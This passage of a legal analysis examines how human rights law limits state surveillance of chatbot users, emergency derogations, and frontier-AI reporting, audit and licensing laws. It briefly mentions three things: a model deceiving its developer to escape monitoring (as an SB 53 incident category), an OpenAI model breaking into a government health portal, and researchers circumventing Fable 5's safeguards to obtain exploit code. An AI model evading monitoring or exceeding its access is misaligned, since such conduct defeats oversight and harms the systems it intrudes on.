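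### Why a duty to regulate does not authorise surveillance

In *Osman*, the court held that police must prevent crime in a way that "fully respects" other guarantees, including the rights to liberty and privacy in Articles 5 and 8. For that reason, it would not criticise the police for giving weight to the presumption of innocence, or for not arresting the suspect, Paget-Lewis, or searching his home when they reasonably believed they lacked grounds. A state can therefore respect a suspect's rights without breaching its duty to protect life under Article 2, even if the suspect later kills someone.

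Other human rights bodies also say that states must stay within international law when they protect people from graver threats. General Comment 36 tells states to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups "in accordance with their international obligations". The ACHPR, the African Union's human rights commission, calls for a robust response to terrorism that respects human rights law at all times.

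The duty to intervene covers only measures within the authorities' existing legal powers, so police cannot use it to claim new ones. A legislature could create new powers, and a government might argue that the duty to regulate requires this, but the new law would still have to pass the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. The duty to protect life gives the government a legitimate aim and a weighty interest in the proportionality test, but it does not show that scanning would work or that audits would not be enough.

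A government cannot easily claim that Article 2 requires it to scan conversations, because the court lets states choose how to protect life. That latitude applies when someone complains that the state has done too little, but a state that watches people in secret must still show that the surveillance is strictly necessary.

Supporters of monitoring can argue that people must be alive to benefit from privacy, and that no state may suspend the right to life even in an emergency. Both points are true, and they matter most when there is specific evidence of a threat. If auditors found that one company's customers were getting usable instructions for making a pathogen, the government might be obliged to act. It could order the company to block those requests, limit the relevant tools to verified laboratories and seek warrants for the accounts involved. To justify searching everyone else's conversations,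 it would first have to explain why these steps were not enough.

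## Suspending rights in an emergency, and the rights that cannot be suspended

Article 4 of the ICCPR and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allow governments to derogate from, or formally suspend, some rights during a public emergency, including privacy and freedom of expression. A government could try this if its monitoring plans fail the ordinary test of legality, necessity and proportionality, but a derogation would rarely help it prevent catastrophic misuse. The conditions are hard to meet before an attack, and the ordinary rules already allow most of what a state could justify in an emergency.

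### What a state must do to suspend a right

Both treaties allow states to suspend rights only in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) states that not every disturbance or catastrophe qualifies. Under the Siracusa Principles, the danger must be actual or imminent and must affect the whole population and all or part of the country. It must also threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights.

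Under the ICCPR, the government must officially proclaim the emergency and follow its own constitution in doing so. It must then immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why. Under the European Convention, it must inform the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), a summary of the case law by the court's staff, reports that a notice 12 days after the measures took effect was soon enough, but delays of three and four months were too long. Article 15 does not apply without a public notice, so an intelligence agency could not suspend chatbot users' privacy rights in secret and cite the emergency as justification years later.

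Even in a genuine emergency, the state has to show that the situation strictly requires each measure. This requirement limits how long a measure lasts, where it applies and what it covers. The Siracusa Principles rule out a derogation where ordinary restrictions would be adequate, and any measure that responds merely to "an apprehension of potential danger". The UN Human Rights Committee thinks ordinary restrictions, for example on movement or assembly, are generally enough even in a natural disaster or a major industrial accident.

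Emergency measures under the ICCPR may not discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. Courts must also stay open. A state can adjust court procedures, but the UN Human Rights Committee says it must still provide an effective remedy, allow only courts to convict people of crimes, and preserve the presumption of innocence. If scanning software wrongly flagged a user as a terrorist, that user would still need a way to challenge what the police did next.

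The state must also use its emergency powers only for the emergency it declared. France derogated from the European Convention after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, telling the Council of Europe that it wanted to prevent further attacks. Weeks later, it confined two activists to their homes during the Paris climate summit because it feared they would join violent protests. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide sur l’article 15 de la Convention européenne des droits de l’homme* (2025), the court ruled in *Domenjoud v. France* (2024) that France had not convincingly linked one of the two orders to the fight against terrorism, so the derogation did not cover that order. Similarly, a government that suspended privacy rights to find people building biological weapons could not rely on the derogation to monitor protesters.

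The Siracusa Principles call for the legislature to review the need for the measures promptly and periodically, and for the state to end the derogation as soon as it can. The state must then restore all rights in full and compensate people who suffered injustice. After emergency scanning, restoring rights would presumably mean deleting most of the stored conversations, since users would not have their privacy back while the police kept the archive.

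### Lawless and Belmarsh

The European court defined an emergency in *Lawless v Ireland (No 3)* (1961), its first judgment on derogation, as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency which affects the whole population" and threatens the organised life of the community. The French text also requires the danger to be imminent. The English text omits that word, but later cases confirm that an emergency must be actual or imminent.

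In July 1957, Irish police arrested Gerard Lawless, who had admitted belonging to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), an armed group that wanted to end British rule in Northern Ireland. The justice minister ordered his detention, and he spent five months in military custody without charge or trial. The European Court of Human Rights found that this conflicted with the right to liberty, because the Convention allows preventive arrest only to bring someone before a judge.

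Ireland still won, because the court accepted its derogation. The judges pointed to a secret army on Irish territory, its operations across the border and a steady rise in violence since the previous autumn. They accepted that the ordinary courts had been unable to stop the violence. They also gave weight to the safeguards, which included supervision by parliament and a commission that could review each detention. The government had offered to release any detainee who promised to obey the law, and Lawless left the camp the day after he promised to do so.

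The second leading case began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Britain suspected some foreign residents of supporting al-Qaeda but could not deport them because they risked torture or other ill-treatment in their home countries. It was the only Council of Europe state to derogate from the right to liberty in response to the attacks, and Parliament passed a law that let the government detain these suspects indefinitely without trial. The case is known as Belmarsh, after the London prison that held some of them.

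In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but ruled that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminatory. Only Lord Hoffmann denied that there was an emergency. He thought terrorists could kill many people without endangering the country's institutions or its existence as a community.

The law's main weakness was that it applied only to foreigners. A committee reviewing it for Parliament had learned that nearly half of the people the authorities suspected of involvement in international terrorism were British. If the state could manage the threat from British suspects without locking them up, it was hard to see why it had to lock up the foreign ones. The foreign suspects could also leave for any country that would take them, which made little sense if they were too dangerous to be free. One went to Morocco after three days in custody,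 and another went to France after about three months.

British judges can declare that an Act of Parliament breaches the Convention, but they cannot strike it down, so the ruling did not free anyone immediately. Most of the remaining detainees left custody only in March 2005. The detainees took their case to Strasbourg, where the British government, unusually, challenged its own highest court's decision. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights said it would depart from the House of Lords only if the Lords had misapplied the law on derogations or reached a manifestly unreasonable conclusion. It upheld their decision on both points.

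The 2009 judgment is the most helpful precedent for a government that wants to act early against AI misuse. The court held that a state does not have to wait for a disaster before responding, and it took account of the London bombings of July 2005, which happened years after Britain had derogated. It also accepted a wider range of threats than Lord Hoffmann had. But a government that scanned only foreigners' conversations with chatbots would repeat Britain's mistake unless it could show that citizens posed a much smaller risk.

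National courts often take the same approach as the House of Lords. A 2024 report on emergencies around the world by the International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, found that domestic courts tend to examine particular measures critically but rarely deny that an emergency exists. The European court, however, rejected the claim of an emergency in *Dareskizb v. Armenia* (2021) because Armenia could not show that post-election protests threatened the life of the nation.

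### Could AI misuse count as an emergency?

The answer depends on how close the danger is and what the government proposes to do about it. Three invented cases show the difference.

In the first, government scientists forecast that within a year, new open models will let small groups build a pandemic weapon. Nobody has identified a group that is trying. The government has some good arguments for a derogation. The European court accepts that Article 15 is meant to protect people from future risks, and it leaves states a wide margin of appreciation in judging whether an emergency exists. A contagious disease could also spread widely before a parliament could pass a law.

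But this forecast would probably not be enough. In both Lawless and Belmarsh, the danger came from an organisation that existed and had already killed people. Here the danger depends on models that do not yet exist, and on someone wanting to use them and succeeding. That is close to the potential danger that the Siracusa Principles exclude. A year's warning also gives the legislature time to pass ordinary laws that do not require a derogation, such as licensing rules for frontier developers. If the forecast justified declaring an emergency this year, a similar forecast could justify declaring one every year as models improved.

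In the second case, an informant reports that four people in one city have grown a contagious pathogen with a chatbot's help and plan to release it within two weeks, but does not know their names. This danger is imminent, and if the pathogen could cause a pandemic, it threatens the whole population. If the four had instead made ricin, which does not spread from person to person, they might kill dozens without endangering the nation, and the state would have to rely on its ordinary powers.

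Even with the contagious pathogen, the government would struggle to show that it needed to read everyone's conversations. It knows the city, the pathogen and roughly when the group was working, so it could ask AI companies to search for accounts that match those details. Under *Szabó and Vissy*, it could also begin urgent surveillance before a judge had approved it. A derogation might allow a broader search for a few days, or let the police hold suspects for longer before a court hearing, but it would not easily cover a search of the whole country for any sign of extremism.

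In the third case, the attack has happened and a manufactured disease is spreading through several cities. Few judges would deny that this is an emergency. Quarantines and travel limits would slow the disease directly, but scanning chatbot conversations would help only to find the attackers or prevent a second release. If investigators had reason to fear a second release, a brief, broad search for people working with the same pathogen might be strictly necessary. Once they had arrested the group, the justification would weaken quickly. The European court held in *Baş v. Turkey* (2020) that it must apply the test more strictly as an emergency becomes less intense.

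Monitoring users could save the most lives before a pathogen is released, but that is also when a government has the most difficulty proving that an emergency exists. At that stage, the state probably cannot suspend everyone's privacy based on a forecast, but it can still supervise developers, investigate suspects and limit access to dangerous tools under ordinary law. These powers make the flaw in the treaties less serious than supporters of early action may think.

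### The rights that no emergency can suspend

Each treaty lists rights that a state may never suspend. The table shows whether each treaty, taken on its own, lets a state suspend the rights most relevant to AI monitoring.

| Right | ICCPR | European Convention | American Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | No | No, except for deaths from lawful acts of war | No |
| Freedom from torture | No | No | No |
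| Freedom from retroactive criminal punishment | No | No | No |
| Freedom of thought | No | Yes | Yes |
| Taking part in government | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expression | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three treaties also forbid suspending the ban on slavery. The ICCPR further forbids suspending the right to recognition as a person before the law and the bans on imprisonment for contractual debt and on medical or scientific experiments without consent.

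The two entries that would allow a state to suspend freedom of thought are misleading in practice, because both regional treaties forbid emergency measures that conflict with a state's other international obligations. Every member of the Council of Europe is also a party to the ICCPR, so none of them can suspend a right that the ICCPR protects from suspension just because the shorter European list omits it.

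The American Convention, which covers much of Latin America and the Caribbean, has the longest list of rights that cannot be suspended. It includes political participation, nationality, the rights of the family and the child, and the court procedures needed to protect the other rights on the list. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 1987 that these procedures include habeas corpus, which lets a detained person have a judge review the detention. The list covers freedom of conscience and religion but not freedom of thought, which the treaty puts in the same article as freedom of expression. The United States signed the treaty in 1977 but never ratified it.

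The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no derogation clause. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights concluded in a 1995 case against Chad that states therefore cannot suspend Charter rights, even during a civil war. States can still restrict many of these rights under the Charter's ordinary rules, so an African government could respond to an AI-assisted attack but would have to justify each measure under those rules.

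#### Retroactive crimes

The ban on retroactive criminal laws matters to AI developers because they cannot recall published model weights. Suppose a company lawfully published a model in 2025 and someone used it two years later to kill thousands of people. The state could not then make the 2025 publication a crime and prosecute the company's managers for it. Prosecutors could charge the managers only with offences that existed when they acted and clearly covered what they did. The US Constitution separately bans retroactive criminal laws.

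The state could still act against the model. In Lawless, a man was detained under a law that had come into force three days before his arrest. The European Court of Human Rights held that this was not retroactive punishment, since the detention's only purpose was to prevent future harm. By that reasoning, a government could ban further distribution of the 2025 model and prosecute anyone who ignored the ban. A heavy fine for the original release would be riskier, because European judges look at whether a measure is a punishment in substance, whatever the law calls it.

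#### Torture

The treaties forbid police to hurt a detainee who may know where a pathogen is hidden in order to get the answer, however many lives are at stake. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European court found a violation where police had threatened a kidnapper with pain in the hope of saving a child's life. The child was already dead, but the court made clear that the ban would have applied even if the child had been alive.

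The International Law Association describes how governments try to get around the ban on torture by arguing that a practice does not count as torture. They seldom announce that they are suspending the ban itself. After the 2001 attacks, US government lawyers approved methods such as waterboarding, in which interrogators make a prisoner feel that he is drowning, arguing that these methods did not breach the UN Convention against Torture. The UN committee that monitors the treaty rejected that argument. Governments could treat freedom of thought in a similar way, because a state that wants to read private conversations has a reason to argue that they do not count as thought.

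### Are chatbot conversations thoughts?

The ICCPR lists freedom of thought among the rights that cannot be suspended because, in the view of the UN Human Rights Committee, no emergency can make suspending it necessary. Freedom of opinion is not on the list, but the Committee extended the same reasoning to it in General Comment 34. Article 19 protects holding an opinion separately from expressing one. A state can restrict or suspend freedom of expression, but the Committee permits no exception to the right to hold opinions.

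If a private conversation with a chatbot is protected only as communication, a state can read it under ordinary privacy rules or, in a severe enough emergency, under a derogation. But if it is protected as thought, the state may never force its disclosure.

People use chatbots to work through unsettled ideas that they may never act on, much as they might use a diary. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 1993 that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued in a 2015 report on encryption that people now hold opinions digitally, for example in search histories and files stored online. Someone who types a political or religious doubt into a chatbot seems to be holding an opinion in much the same way.

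A chatbot user sends their words to a company, whose system replies, so courts would find it natural to treat the exchange as correspondence, which the treaties protect under privacy. Police in many countries can read a diary with a warrant, even though a diary is more private than a chatbot conversation. Freedom of thought allows no exceptions, so if every chatbot conversation counted as thought, a judge could not grant a warrant even for the account of a user who had described a plan to release a pathogen the next day. Courts are unlikely to accept that result.

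A narrower and more convincing argument is that the state may read some conversations under the rules on privacy, but may not punish or intimidate people for the opinions it finds there. Someone who writes that humanity deserves to die out has stated an opinion. If they also ask how to grow a dangerous pathogen and order the equipment, they have begun to prepare a crime, and police could treat the opinion as evidence of motive. But if police visited everyone who had only stated the opinion to discourage such views, they would interfere with freedom of opinion, which General Comment 34 protects against harassment and intimidation.

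This distinction also affects how a government could design scanning software. A filter that detects requests for help with weapons mainly affects privacy, but a system that infers users' beliefs and ranks them by how radical they seem comes much closer to what no state may do, even in an emergency. The two can overlap, since software designed to predict who might attack will probably use people's opinions as clues.

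The right to privacy keeps some protection even when a state suspends it. The UN Human Rights Committee says no right in the ICCPR ever stops applying entirely, because each emergency measure must still be necessary. Duroy and Scheinin's broader view of the essence of privacy would protect many conversations with chatbots without having to classify them as thoughts, but no international court has decided the question.

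### Why governments rarely suspend rights formally

The International Law Association reports that 107 states declared an emergency at home during the COVID-19 pandemic, but only 31 notified a treaty body. Belgium decided it could justify its restrictions under the ordinary limits on rights. Lithuania considered a derogation in 2020 before reaching the same conclusion.

What a state gains legally by derogating depends on which right it suspends. The European Convention allows detention only for reasons on a closed list, so a state that wants to detain people for any other reason has to derogate. In 1988, in a case from Northern Ireland, the European court ruled that Britain had violated the Convention by holding terrorism suspects for more than four days without bringing them before a judge. Britain then derogated and kept the power, and in 1993 the court accepted the derogation in another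 case from Northern Ireland.

A derogation is less useful to a government that wants to monitor conversations, because ordinary limitations on rights already let it weigh security against privacy and expression. European judges take a crisis into account whether or not the state has derogated. They tend to give a derogating state more latitude, but the International Law Association finds that they have become stricter in recent years. It also reports that neither the UN Human Rights Committee nor the Inter-American Court has ever upheld a measure on the basis of an emergency clause.

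A formal derogation also has political drawbacks, because the government has to admit publicly that the situation is exceptional and that it may be breaking its normal commitments. Russia never derogated during the second war in Chechnya, probably because it refused to acknowledge that there was an armed conflict. States that declared an emergency also drew closer scrutiny from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which singled them out in its annual report from 1996 to 2016. A government that feared AI-assisted terrorism might prefer to pass an ordinary surveillance law instead of declaring an emergency.

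Users benefit somewhat when a state chooses not to derogate, because the full ordinary test still applies. The International Law Association argues that courts should judge emergency measures at least as strictly when a state has not derogated as when it has. Talk of an emergency can make legislators and judges less critical, and some national constitutions place few limits on emergency powers. The UN Human Rights Committee may have been thinking of these dangers when it encouraged states to handle COVID-19 through ordinary restrictions if they could.

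But when a state relies on ordinary law instead of declaring an emergency, users get no public notice of which rights it has suspended and why, and other governments and human rights groups find it harder to follow what is happening. An ordinary law also doesn't automatically expire when the crisis ends. West Germany changed its code of criminal procedure in the 1970s in response to left-wing terrorism without declaring an emergency, and the International Law Association cites this as an example of how exceptional measures can become normal.

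A legislature can provide that openness without derogating. If it wanted AI companies to scan conversations because of a particular threat, it could describe the threat in the law, specify what the software may look for and set an end date for the power. The government would then have to meet the ordinary test, and the public would know most of what they would have learned from a notice of derogation.

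## Reporting duties, audits and inspections for AI developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to disclose risks and dangerous incidents. These are ordinary laws that suspend no rights, and they mostly require documents about models, not information about users. Courts will probably accept most of these duties, but the legal case is weak for orders to publish opinions and for inspections that a company cannot challenge beforehand.

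### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then adds and how it protects the model's weights from theft. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. Companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its framework.

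Developers may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the original for five years. Incident reports and the quarterly summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the public gets only a yearly report with anonymised totals.

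SB 53's list of reportable incidents is short. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that discovers a customer has obtained usable instructions for making a pathogen would probably have nothing to report if nobody has released the pathogen, although this is the kind of warning governments most want.

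New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait to finish its own investigation before reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027.

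New York also created an office to administer the Act and allowed the office to add reporting duties by regulation. A large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in the state only if it files a statement of its owners and contacts and pays a share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the Act gives the office no grounds to reject a complete and truthful statement.

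Illinois went further by requiring audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework and the law's publication rules. Nobody has to check whether the framework is adequate, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly right to present the law as a shift from relying on companies' own documents to verifying them.

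The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. Auditors may read unredacted files, but the developer can require them to do so on its premises and can limit the notes they take. The state then receives a redacted copy of the audit report. The Act allows these restrictions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security and public safety. It does not mention users' privacy, which is odd because the file on a dangerous incident may well contain users' conversations.

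The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives signatories two days to report a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

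The Commission can also demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. None of the three American laws gives officials a comparable power. The table gives the main figures. The Illinois penalties are taken from the summary in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Law | Models covered | Deadline for incident reports | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
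|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Evaluation by the Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

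New York and Illinois also copy California's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers and its $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. In California and New York, the main fines apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but don't face these fines if they fail to.

The American fines are low for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, whereas a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of €600 million. Modest fines make the state laws easier to defend as proportionate, but a company might also decide that paying a fine would cost less than reporting.

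### Proposals in Washington and Canberra

No federal law generally requires American developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, as CNA reported in September 2026. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but a test result that shows dangerous model behaviour may not require any disclosure.

The FRONTIER Act would require companies training frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks and report safety incidents, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill's auditors would need a federal licence, so developers should find it harder than in Illinois to shop around for a lenient auditor. Representative Trahan's office expects the bill to bring the California, New York and Illinois rules under federal law. Crowell & Moring's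 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November, and also describes a power to suspend dangerous models.

Australia's plans grew out of an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into a government health statistics portal. OpenAI told the government only in September, by emailing a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Even California's law might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, because nobody was hurt.

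On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would require frontier developers to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the government's definition of frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". This definition would do badly under the legality test because no company could tell from it whether the law applied to them. The government has not yet set thresholds, deadlines or penalty amounts, or published a draft law.

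### The 2023 order and the Defense Production Act

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest training runs under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law passed to secure military supplies during the Korean War. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) lists training activities, cybersecurity and safety test results among the required disclosures. The reporting threshold for training runs was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report who held the model weights, and anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster had to report its location and power.

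The order's legal basis was a section of the Act that lets the president require reports and inspect records and premises, either to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that Biden stretched this power too far. Past presidents used the Act to obtain scarce physical goods, such as minerals, ventilators and vaccines, whereas AI models were not scarce and the order sought only information. Mehra thinks courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for a decision of great economic or political significance.

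The objection is serious but somewhat overstated. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies, including attacks. The aims Mehra criticises, such as reducing discrimination and labelling AI content, come from the order's general statements of purpose, while its reporting section concerned models that might help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control. Mehra accepts that a narrower order would probably survive if it made companies disclose security weaknesses that foreign adversaries could exploit.

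President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on the question. That ended the reporting duty but left the Defense Production Act unchanged. Most of the Act's powers, including the power to demand reports, expire unless Congress renews them. Congress let the Act lapse in 1990 and was working on a renewal in 2025. To bring the reports back, a president would need the power to be in force and would face Mehra's objection again, but a new statute would avoid both problems.

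### Inspections and the chance to object first

Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four, because owners had no opportunity to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The Court did not object to the duty to keep the register. Police could still demand to see it in writing, without a warrant, as long as an owner who objected could ask a judge to cancel the demand.

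The Court allows surprise inspections more readily in closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it counted only four of these: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. A government could argue that frontier AI belongs with them. The Court said that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public, which would be hard to say of a model that helps novices build biological weapons. But regulation of frontier AI is very recent, so a legislature would be unwise to rely on this exception.

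State reporting laws easily satisfy the Fourth Amendment. In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court upheld an agency's demand for reports because the agency had authority to make it, the demand was reasonably definite and the information was relevant. A developer that misses a reporting deadline in California also gets a court hearing before it has to pay a fine.

The FRONTIER Act's audits, which could happen at any time, come closer to the problem in *Patel*. A court might well object if a developer faced an automatic penalty for turning an auditor away. Congress could solve this by letting the developer ask a judge to narrow the demand, as long as the developer preserved the files in the meantime.

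European law also limits inspections of offices. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that France violated Article 8 when its competition inspectors raided 56 companies and seized several thousand documents without a judge's permission. The court found no violation in *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), where tax officials demanded a copy of a server that three companies shared. The copy contained a lot of material unrelated to tax, but it stayed sealed while the companies challenged the demand, and the officials would have to destroy it after their review.

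An AI developer may keep safety tests and users' conversations on the same system, so inspectors who copied a whole server could obtain the private messages of thousands of people. The Norwegian safeguards would then be a minimum, and a better rule would require the developer to separate the conversations from the safety tests before the inspectors arrived.

### When disclosure becomes compelled speech

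The First Amendment restricts orders to speak as well as bans on speech. The most lenient test for such orders comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The US Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention those costs. Under this test, a state may require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement serves to prevent deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

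In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that test to a California law, which required pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or cheap abortions. The Court held that the law was probably unconstitutional because the notice concerned someone else's services and a controversial subject. It added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

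*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A federal appeals court decided that X would probably win its challenge, because the law made companies take positions on contested political questions. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. Those assessments went only to the state, so keeping reports confidential is not enough by itself to make a reporting duty constitutional.

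AI laws avoid most of this trouble when they require companies to report facts. Reporting the date of an incident, the computing power used to train a model or its score on a test doesn't commit a company to a political view. A requirement to assess risk is more vulnerable to legal challenge, because it may call for a judgement on which experts disagree, such as how likely a model is to help someone kill more than 50 people. California reduces this legal risk by letting companies describe their own methods in their own words. A law that made developers report how their models handle "extremism" or "political bias" would have the same problem as the social media law.

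The disclosure requirement most likely to survive in court is therefore a confidential report of a specific fact that the company already knows and that bears on physical danger, such as the theft of a model's weights. Even under strict scrutiny the state would have a good case, since preventing mass death is a compelling interest and a short factual report is a narrow way to pursue it. Requiring developers to publish test results is legally riskier, but the results resemble ordinary product information. An order to warn customers that a model could cause a catastrophe would be the hardest to defend if the developer sincerely disagreed.

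### Self-incrimination and trade secrets

A developer that reports an incident may give prosecutors evidence against itself. In the United States it cannot refuse to report on that ground, because the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), people who hold a company's records must produce them even if the records incriminate them personally, though prosecutors may not tell a jury who handed them over. An engineer could still refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him.

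EU law protects companies slightly more. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a cartel case, the EU Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand documents and facts but could not force a company to admit that it had broken the law. By that reasoning, the Commission could ask an AI developer when it discovered a breach and what it did next, but not whether it had been negligent.

The Australian government has accepted a review's recommendation to consider criminal penalties for serious breaches of the rules. The review also suggested making it a crime not to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australia will soon have to decide whether officials can use incident reports against the companies that file them. Piper Alderman points out that the government's announcement does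 not address this. If officials can use the reports this way, lawyers will make them as short and vague as possible. But full immunity would let a reckless company protect itself by reporting promptly. A reasonable compromise would keep the report itself out of court but let prosecutors use evidence they find elsewhere.

Trade secrets give developers only a limited objection to disclosure rules. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising confidentiality. A company that submits data knowing that the government may publish them has no such claim. The three state laws avoid most of this problem by allowing redactions, but the developer makes the first decision about what to redact, which is a reason to let someone outside the company read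 the original, as Illinois does.

### Monitoring chips instead of conversations

A state does not need access to logs to find out who is training very large models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could securely report how much computing they had done, which other chips they were connected to and where they were. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 12 days at full speed. A regulator could detect it from the number of chips and their running time, without seeing anything users had typed.

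Few other people would be affected, since high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Chip reports could also replace some inspections, because officials could compare a developer's declarations with the totals from its chips instead of searching its offices for evidence of a secret training run. Chip monitoring is therefore a plausible milder alternative to an inspection under the necessity test.

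Chip-based monitoring is a poor alternative to scanning conversations because it serves a different aim. The chips' totals would not show that one customer was asking about pathogens, or that someone had modified a small open model at home. The technology is also unfinished, and O'Gara and colleagues want more research on stopping skilled attackers, possibly including states, from tampering with the chips.

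The privacy advantage depends on what the chips report. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss chips that would report what data and training techniques a developer used and when it deployed a model, which could reveal far more about its business and perhaps its customers. They concede that careless designs could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. They describe chips that would run only with a valid licence, which would let whoever issued the licences shut down a dangerous training run or a political opponent's data centre.

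A legislature could reduce this danger by limiting the reports to a few totals and giving the agency that reads them no power to switch anything off. It should also let companies challenge the reporting rules in court before the chips go into use, because a chip that reports automatically gives its owner no chance to object to individual demands. The Los Angeles hotel law had the same defect.

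## Licences, access bans and shutdown orders

Officials can learn through a reporting duty that a model is dangerous, but they need a licence requirement or a shutdown power to stop it. The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but for 18 days in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to impose something close to a licence requirement on two Anthropic models. A legislature could probably create such a power for dangerous models. A president who acts without legislation has a weaker legal case, as does any government that requires a permit to publish.

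### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share the same underlying system. Anyone could use Fable 5, which blocked many requests about cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations for defensive work. Within three days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

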